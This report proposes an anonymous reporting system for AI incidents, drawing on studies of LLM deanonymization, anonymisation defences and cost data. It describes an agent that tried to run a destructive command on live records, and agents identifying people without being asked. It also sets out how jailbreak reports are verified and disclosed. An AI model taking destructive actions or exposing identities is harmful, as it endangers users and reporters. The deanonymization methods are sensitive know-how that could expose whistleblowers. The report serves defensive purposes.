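Until recently, identifying an anonymous writer from clues in the text took skill and many hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed that language models can do much of this work for $1 to $4 per person. They gave an AI agent a summary of someone's posts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, with names and links removed. The agent then searched the web for the person.

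For larger tests they built a pipeline. One model extracts clues from the posts, a search finds the most similar profiles, and another model compares the best candidates and decides whether to name one. In the results, recall is the share of people whom the attack correctly identified, and precision is the share of its guesses that were right:

| Text to identify | Searched among | Recall | Precision |
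|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | The open web | 67% | 90% |
| 33 scientists' interviews about AI | The open web | 27% | 82% |
| 987 LinkedIn profiles, to match with Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
| 5,000 Reddit users' earlier comments, to match with later ones | 10,000 profiles | About a third | 99% |

An older method that compared lists of attributes had a recall of 0.1% on the LinkedIn task. The number of accounts had little effect on the pipeline's recall, which at 90% precision fell from 68% among 1,000 accounts to 55% among 89,000. How much people had written mattered far more. When the pipeline had only film discussions, it identified 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

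Anthropic published a collection of interviews after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) linked six of 24 of these interviews to specific scientific works. Nobody can be certain that the matches are right, because the interviewees haven't confirmed them.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by generating 822 interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The best models named the right person in about 48% of cases, taking between 41 seconds and just over four minutes on average. Three models with freely downloadable weights identified the person in 15–28% of cases without searching the web, from what they had learned in training. A company could run such a model on its own computers, where no AI provider could refuse the request.

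An agent may also identify someone without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes did this during ordinary tasks. If a database analyst asks an agent to check the engineer's report against public sources, the answer might therefore include the engineer's name, and the analyst would then have a record of it.

### From public posts to a short report

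These experiments probably overstate what a stranger could learn from an incident report. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who had publicly linked their accounts may have shared more than someone trying to hide would. The interviewees in Wen and Li's test all had public web pages. The engineer's report is a few paragraphs about an event that left no public trace, so a web search might find nothing to match it with.

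Her employer is in a much better position because it has access records, shift rosters and years of her messages, and it needs to choose among five people instead of 89,000. No attacker in these experiments had an employer's records, but research on writing style gives some idea of how much these advantages help.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested a model on news articles, giving it measurements such as sentence length and the range of words used. They scored it from 0 to 1, combining precision and recall. In tests of whether one particular person had written an article, it scored 0.62 with five samples of that person's work and 0.83 with 500. With ten suspects and 500 samples from each, it scored 0.36. When it had to search a database of authors without a list of suspects, the right name was among its top three results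 only 16% of the time.

So style is weak evidence for picking an author out of a large group, but it may help a manager who has already narrowed the list to five people. In Wen and Li's test, attackers sometimes rejected the right person after finding them in the search results, and in 82% of those cases they named someone else. A manager who made the same mistake could punish someone who didn't write the report.

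AI companies investigate suspected leaks, as OpenAI did before it dismissed the three safety researchers. But that case isn't evidence that a company can identify a source from a text, because OpenAI may not have needed to trace an unknown writer.

### Rewriting the text

The most common defence, software that removes names, places and dates, performs badly. Wen and Li applied one such tool, Microsoft's Presidio, to 143 interviews that at least one of their attackers had already identified. At least one attacker still identified 85% of them, because the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a length of time. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, found that a commercial tool left 74% of the information in a set of medical texts exposed.

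Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing the attackers' average success from 75% to 34%. But some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details would also be a poor choice for a safety report, since an investigator might act on them.

A language model can rewrite the whole text, but if the engineer used a commercial chatbot, its provider would receive the original. She could avoid this by running a model on her own computer. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested a method that suits such models. It finds the risky passages, replaces only those, and then checks several candidate versions for remaining clues and lost information. They tried it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had identified, using three attacking models:

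| Treatment | Interviews still identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 11–18 |
| The new method, looking for eight fixed kinds of clue | 3–14 |
| The new method, also looking for clues specific to each text | 0–7 |

The detailed instructions protected people less than the short ones, possibly because they also listed what to preserve. The best version of the new method kept about 76% of the information that researchers wanted from the interviews, but it used a model that searched the web to help find the extra clues. The engineer would be unwise to let a model search the web for details of her unpublished report, so she might have to settle for the fixed list.

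Evidence is mixed on whether rewriting a text hides its author's style. Staufer and colleagues' tool lowered software's accuracy at identifying a film review's author among 62 people from 99% to 31%, which is still about 19 times better than guessing. In Zhang and Zhang's test, a plain paraphrase lowered the score against a single suspect only from 0.83 to 0.76, while a rewrite aimed at the author's particular habits lowered it to 0.56, close to chance. Pham and colleagues found that two rewriting tools made almost no difference. Their attack compared meaning as well as wording, and a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning.

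Rewriting a flaw report can also make it less credible. Recipients who have spent a year rejecting machine-written reports may distrust a smooth, impersonal account, so the engineer would need to keep the facts that let someone check the report.

### Categories and levels of detail

A form with fixed choices removes the reporter's writing style. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to contain many reports. They would also vary the level of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, someone who needs to reproduce the event, or a court. They haven't tested the scheme, which is mainly meant to protect companies' secrets and personal data in general, but it could also protect reporters.

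Combinations of broad categories can still be rare. Suppose a database uses 10 industries, 12 kinds of failure and 6 levels of autonomy. That makes 720 combinations, so 500 reports would average less than one per combination. The database could withhold any combination with fewer than five reports, but readers would never learn of the rarest failures, which may be the ones they most need to know about. Someone could also file false reports to find out what the database is withholding. If a company submits four false reports in one combination and the database then publishes a total of five, the company knows that somebody else filed a report in that combination.

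Different readers can receive different levels of detail, and the developer usually receives the most. FLARE-AI, for example, sends full technical details to the developer and less to public databases. This order is wrong for an insider like the engineer, because the developer is her employer. She would want the full account to go to an independent investigator, a shorter one to other developers, and only broad categories to her own company.

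### Waiting, and using an editor

If the report appears three days after the manager closes the ticket, he will suspect whoever objected. A database could publish its reports in monthly batches to hide the day each one arrived. A longer delay might help more. After six months, all 40 members of the project might have heard about the near miss from colleagues, so the manager could no longer assume that the author had opened the log.

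Delaying publication does less to hide the reporter's writing style. Pham and colleagues found it harder to link conversations when the known examples were older, but the company has messages the engineer wrote in the same week as her report, no matter how late the database publishes it. Delay also leaves other developers without a warning, so the database could send them a short one at once and publish the fuller account later.

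A human editor can weigh these drawbacks case by case. NASA's analysts, for instance, blur dates and remove airport names before they publish a pilot's account. Staufer and colleagues cite European and Spanish data-protection authorities who hold that anonymisation can never be fully automated. But an editor at the database can't know that only six people had access to the run. Staufer and colleagues' tool therefore lets the reporter raise or lower the risk it assigns to each word.

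An anonymous mailbox would let the editor and the engineer do this together. The editor could ask how many colleagues knew about the password, and the engineer could ask whether investigators need the time of the shift. Li and colleagues suggest that an editor could also use their software only to mark risky passages, then rewrite them by hand. The editor would still see the unedited report, and a court could order the database's operator to produce it unless staff had deleted it.

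### Claiming one report and exposing another

When the engineer claims her report, she gives readers a sample of her writing with her name on it. Suppose she had also filed a second, riskier report about another product. Park and Sealfon's signatures wouldn't reveal that she signed the second report, but they don't disguise her prose. A reader could compare the two reports and notice the same writing habits, or a detail that only someone with her career would know.

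Lermen and colleagues' Reddit test suggests how well this could work for a prolific writer. The pipeline matched a third of users across a gap of a year, but those users had written far more than two reports. With only two reports to compare, shared facts would probably identify the engineer sooner than shared style would. Once she has named herself, anyone can look up which teams she worked on and when.

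Claiming a report can also expose details that an editor removed. To open her sealed claim, the reporter has to reveal the exact text she committed to, including the expired password and her shift hours if she left them in. She should therefore finish rewriting before she computes the commitment. She should also reread her other anonymous reports before she claims this one.

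## One AI report followed through a combined system

None of the systems described so far combines an anonymous mailbox, a proof of authorship and a private payment. The design below does, but it was devised for this report, and nobody has built or tested it.

Two people use the combined system in this example. The engineer reports the billing agent that tried to delete live records. Nightjar, the bug hunter, reports a jailbreak that works on models from three developers.

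### Three bodies with one job each

A charity runs the intake desk, which receives reports, questions the reporters, warns developers and publishes the lessons. A university lab tests whether each flaw is real. An accounting firm runs the payment office, which checks identities and pays rewards. Each has its own staff and computers, so a court order or an intruder that reaches one doesn't automatically reach the others.

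AI developers could pay for all three without seeing the reports. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority alone funds CHIRP's aviation work, but according to CHIRP (2025) it has no access to the charity's computer systems and receives only anonymised information. The Authority also nominates one of CHIRP's trustees. AI developers shouldn't be able to nominate trustees, because many of the reports would be about them.

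| Whose records | What they show about the engineer | What they show about nightjar |
|---|---|---|
| Intake desk | Her account and answers, but no name | Her handle, prompt and answers |
| Lab | An edited description of the failure | The prompt and the test results |
| Payment office | Her name and the amount, if she ever collects a reward | Her legal name, handle and reward |
| Intake desk and lab | Nothing the desk doesn't already have | Nothing the desk doesn't already have |
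| Intake desk and payment office | A list of reports and a list of paid people, which only dates and amounts could match | Her legal name and everything she sent |
| Lab and payment office | The same two lists, with less detail about each report | Her legal name and, once the desk credits her handle, her report |

### Nine steps

| Step | Simplest tool that works | When something stronger is worth it |
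|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare and redact | The reporter edits her own text | If her employer has years of her messages, a model on her own computer can rewrite it |
| 2. Commit | A time-stamped hash | If her colleagues already have public keys, a claimable ring signature also shows that one of them wrote it |
| 3. Submit | A web form opened in Tor Browser | If courts or intruders are likely to target the desk, SecureDrop |
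| 4. Receive a receipt | Seven random words | Not needed |
| 5. Answer questions | The mailbox those words open | Not needed |
| 6. Verify | The lab repeats the failure | If nobody can repeat it and the report names a company, a proof of employment |
| 7. Publish the lesson | A human editor and monthly batches | Not needed |
| 8. Pay | A bank transfer | If the payer mustn't learn which report earned the money, a blind-signed voucher |
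| 9. Claim credit or stay silent | Opening the hash | Not needed if the hash has two layers |

The two layers solve a problem with the sealed claim described earlier, in which the engineer has to reveal her exact original text, including whatever an editor removed. She makes a new pair of keys for this report only, picks two random numbers, *r* and *s*, and computes:

*h* = H(report, *s*)

*c* = H(*h*, her public key, *r*)

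She has *c* time-stamped and sends it with her report, and the desk prints it beside the published lesson. To claim credit, she reveals *h*, the public key and *r*, and signs a phrase that the person checking her claim has just made up. Anyone can check the revealed values against *c* without seeing the original text. If somebody disputes her claim, she can show the text and *s* to one person both sides trust.

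In step 5, the desk's software should tell staff only that a message is waiting. Curl's maintainers moved their security reports to GitHub early in 2026 and moved back within weeks. One fault listed in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) is that GitHub emailed the maintainers the whole text of every report and didn't let them turn this off.

### The engineer's near miss

In March the engineer writes that an agent with access to live records tried to run a destructive command, which failed for a reason unrelated to any safeguard. She leaves out the company, the customer and the password. She computes *c*, submits the report from her own laptop and memorises seven words. Three days later the desk asks whether the live database and the test copy had similar names. She answers that they differed by one letter.

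The lab can't repeat what happened that night, but it can imitate it. It sets up two databases with nearly identical names and tells several agents to clear the test copy. If an agent picks the wrong database in 1% of runs, the lab has a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once in 300 runs. Seeing it would confirm the hazard without the company's log.

The desk publishes a two-sentence warning in its April batch and a fuller account in September. It edits the fuller account straight away and deletes the original, so that the most revealing version doesn't stay in its files during the six-month delay meant to protect her.

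The lesson applies to any company, so she doesn't have to prove where she works. If she had named her employer, the desk would have asked for some evidence, and she could have shown that she was one of its 2,000 employees. Her complaint about the manager goes to a regulator, because the desk only handles lessons.

Once the lab has confirmed the hazard, the desk signs a $1,000 voucher without seeing its number. The reporter keeps the voucher for at least a year, until enough other people hold vouchers of the same value. The system does not give her credit automatically. She can open *c* in two years, in ten, or never.

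### Nightjar's jailbreak

Nightjar already has an account with the desk under her handle and a record of good reports. She first time-stamps a hash of her report, since somebody else may find the same jailbreak that week. Then she submits the prompt once for all three developers. For each model, she gives the version, the mode and how she reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need these details.

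The lab runs her prompt 20 times on each model. It works 17 times on the first, 12 on the second and 3 on the third. The fund pays for jailbreaks that succeed in at least half of attempts, so the first two results count towards her reward. The desk warns the third developer anyway, because an attacker who tried the prompt ten times on that developer's model would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

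All three developers get the prompt on the same day, with the same 90-day deadline. If one of them announced its fix early, attackers might work out the prompt and use it on the other two.

The payment office sends nightjar $5,000 within two weeks, while the developers are still working on their fixes. The office learns who she is, as HackerOne does now. When the 90 days are up, the desk publishes the lesson without the prompt and credits her handle.

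Under the engineer's settings, nightjar would wait a year for her money and build no reputation in the meantime. The engineer has only one report to make, so she would gain little from the reputation that nightjar's settings make possible. Those settings would also link everything she sent to one handle, and the payment office would know the handle was hers.

The engineer's settings should be the default, because having to ask for them would suggest that a reporter was an insider. But each researcher who chooses a bank transfer leaves the engineer one fewer voucher holder to hide among. The fund could pay researchers slightly more if they took part of the reward in vouchers and waited before redeeming them.

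### Lost receipts, rival claims and false reports

If the engineer forgets her seven words, she can send the desk *h*, her public key, *r* and a fresh signature. The desk checks them against *c* and opens a new mailbox. This doesn't reveal her name, because she made the key only for this report. If she loses *r* instead, she can still ask the desk through the mailbox to vouch for her, as long as the desk still exists. If she loses both, she can no longer claim the report, even if she remembers the night in detail.

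If a colleague copies the published lesson and claims it, the time stamps show that the engineer's version came first. *Lattice-based extended withdrawability* (2026) proves for one design of ring signature that two members can't both validly claim the same signature, but the colleague could avoid this restriction by making his own signature. A dishonest editor could also replace *c* with a different value in print. The engineer should therefore check the page when it appears, and if the value is wrong, she can use her time-stamped original to object.

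Nightjar's rivals are more likely to be honest. If someone else sends a similar prompt in the same week, the lab decides whether both prompts exploit the same weakness. If they do, the two finders split one reward, and the earlier finder gets the larger share. If the fund added money for the second finder, nightjar could profit by sending her own prompt again under another handle.

Lab testing will expose a false jailbreak report, but it may not expose an invented near miss. Someone who had never seen an agent delete anything could make up the engineer's story, and the lab might then find that agents do confuse the two databases. The desk should publish the test result as confirmed and the story as unconfirmed, without naming a company. The person who made up the story might still earn $1,000, which is a fair price for identifying a real hazard.

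### Courts and employers

If a court order reached the intake desk in the first days, the desk would have to hand over the engineer's full text, but it would have no name or network address to give. After that, it would have only the edited account, *c* and any messages still in the mailbox. The desk has to delete on a fixed schedule, because destroying a report after an order arrives could be a crime. NASA cites two exemptions that let it withhold reporters' names from freedom-of-information requests, but rules of that kind wouldn't necessarily stop a judge from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

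A court could also order the desk to start recording its visitors and keep the order secret. Tor should still hide the engineer's IP address, but the content of her next answer might identify her. An order to the payment office would be enough to identify nightjar. She needs secrecy less than she needs a promise from all three developers not to sue her.

Employers sometimes ask staff whether they have reported anything. Between 2011 and 2022, the property company CBRE gave departing employees separation pay only if they signed a statement that they had filed no complaint against it with any federal agency. The SEC (2023) charged CBRE with breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers, and the company paid $375,000 without admitting or denying the findings. That rule protects people who go to the SEC, so it probably wouldn't cover a report to a charity. If the engineer's company used a similar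 form, she would have to lie, admit that she had reported, or give up the money. Software can't change that, so a law against asking the question would help her more.

The design can at least avoid helping the company identify the reporter. The desk prints a random value beside every report that arrives without *c*, and it refuses repudiable ring signatures because the company could use them to clear the other four suspects.

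An employer may also look for evidence outside the system. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters about a senior employee. According to Gulf Times, contacts in the United States supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage on the first letter. The bank's security staff then searched unsuccessfully for video of the person who bought it. Courthouse News' *UK Authority Fines Barclays CEO in Whistleblower Affair* reports that British regulators fined Staley £642,430. The FCA, the country's financial regulator, said Barclays would have to report on how it handled whistleblowing cases.

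The minute the engineer connected to the intake desk could help identify her, much as a postmark could. Her manager could compare it with network logs or with the times she was away from her own desk, so the intake staff should never disclose even the day a report arrived.

### A flood of machine-written reports

By mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*. Most were detailed and far better than before, but dealing with them took up almost all of Stenberg's days.

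Refusing to pay for reports might not prevent a flood. Curl's reports dropped substantially after it ended its bounty in January, but they reached the new high within months. Money also can't be the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had no similar increase in the year before curl's bounty ended, according to HackerOne's figures. Stenberg decided against charging reporters a fee because international payments and refunds take work and some people with real findings would stay away.

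Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software but still pays for improvements to the software's security, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Asking for a repair instead of a report is a good filter for open-source code, but it wouldn't work for nightjar or the engineer because neither can change the developers' models.

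Jailbreak reports are fairly easy to filter because the lab can test them automatically. A prompt that works half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, so the lab can reject a prompt after ten straight failures. Rejecting 10,000 useless prompts on three models would take 300,000 attempts, which would cost $3,000 at an assumed one cent each.

Near-miss reports need a human reader. If 200 arrive in a day and staff can read 20, the engineer's report has a one in ten chance of being read. Stenberg would like to limit how often people can report and to require accounts of a certain age, but the second rule would shut out an insider who signs up to report one urgent problem. Stronger cryptography is worth its drawbacks here. The desk could ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the sender holds a valid passport and hasn't already reported that week. It should ask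 only during a flood of reports, because some honest people have no suitable passport or won't trust the software with it.

### What the full version would cost

| System | Reports a year | Yearly cost | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, aviation | 126,000 | $3 million | $24 |
| NASA, railways | 4,000 | $3 million | $750 |
| CHIRP, aviation and shipping | 777 from individuals | £538,000 | £692 |

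An AI incident reporting system that received 1,000 reports a year would be closest in size to CHIRP. CHIRP has five part-time managers, some contractors and nearly 200 volunteer experts, whose time doesn't appear in its accounts. It also received 980 reports that shipping companies passed on, so the figure of £692 per report somewhat overstates its cost. At that figure, and at $1.30 to the pound, an intake desk for AI reports would need about $900,000 a year.

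The lab's cost is harder to estimate. If a skilled tester can handle about one report a day, as Stenberg's experience roughly suggests, three testers could check about 660 a year. At an assumed $250,000 each, including computing, they would cost $750,000. The payment office might charge $100,000. Curl paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. Jailbreak bounties are much higher, so the fund might budget for 100 rewards averaging $3,000.

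The total is about $2.1 million a year, or roughly $2,000 a report. If AI specialists wouldn't volunteer as pilots and sailors do, and the desk had to pay 200 experts $1,000 a day for three days each, the total would be nearer $2.7 million. A prudent budget would leave room for more. NASA's contract for running and developing its two systems allows for up to $38.4 million over five years, or $7.7 million a year. Its 2025 filing gives about $6 million.

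The desk's funding also has to last, since the engineer may not claim her report for ten years. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE CHIRP CHARITABLE TRUST*, CHIRP's income fell from £638,000 in one financial year to £224,000 in the next, while its spending hardly changed. In March 2025 its funds would have covered about four months of spending. The desk should give copies of its published lessons and their *c* values to several libraries, so that she could still prove her claim if the desk closed.

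### A version for a small database

A database with one editor and no money for rewards could manage with a form, a random receipt and a published hash:

1. On her own computer, offline, the reporter generates a random code of 32 characters and computes the hash of her full name followed by the code.
2. She opens the form in Tor Browser and pastes the hash into her report. The FLARE-AI form would do, because it is open source and its file format has a field for a reporter identifier, which could hold the hash.
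3. The form gives her a second random code, which she uses to return and answer questions.
4. The editor removes identifying details and publishes the report with the hash. A public web archive saves a dated copy of the page.
5. To claim credit, she reveals her name and the first code, and anyone can compute the hash again.

She never sends the first code to the database. As with the sealed claim, staff can't test names against the hash, and a colleague can't replace her name with his. But someone else could file a false report with her name in the hash and later reveal the name, so a claim should count only if the person named makes it herself.

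This version has no lab, so the editor would have to mark most reports as unconfirmed. At CHIRP's cost per report, 50 reports a year would cost about $45,000, perhaps enough for a half-time editor. The database also needs a second way to receive reports. CHIRP once had to post other ways to get in touch after a licensing problem at its IT supplier stopped new reporters from using its website.
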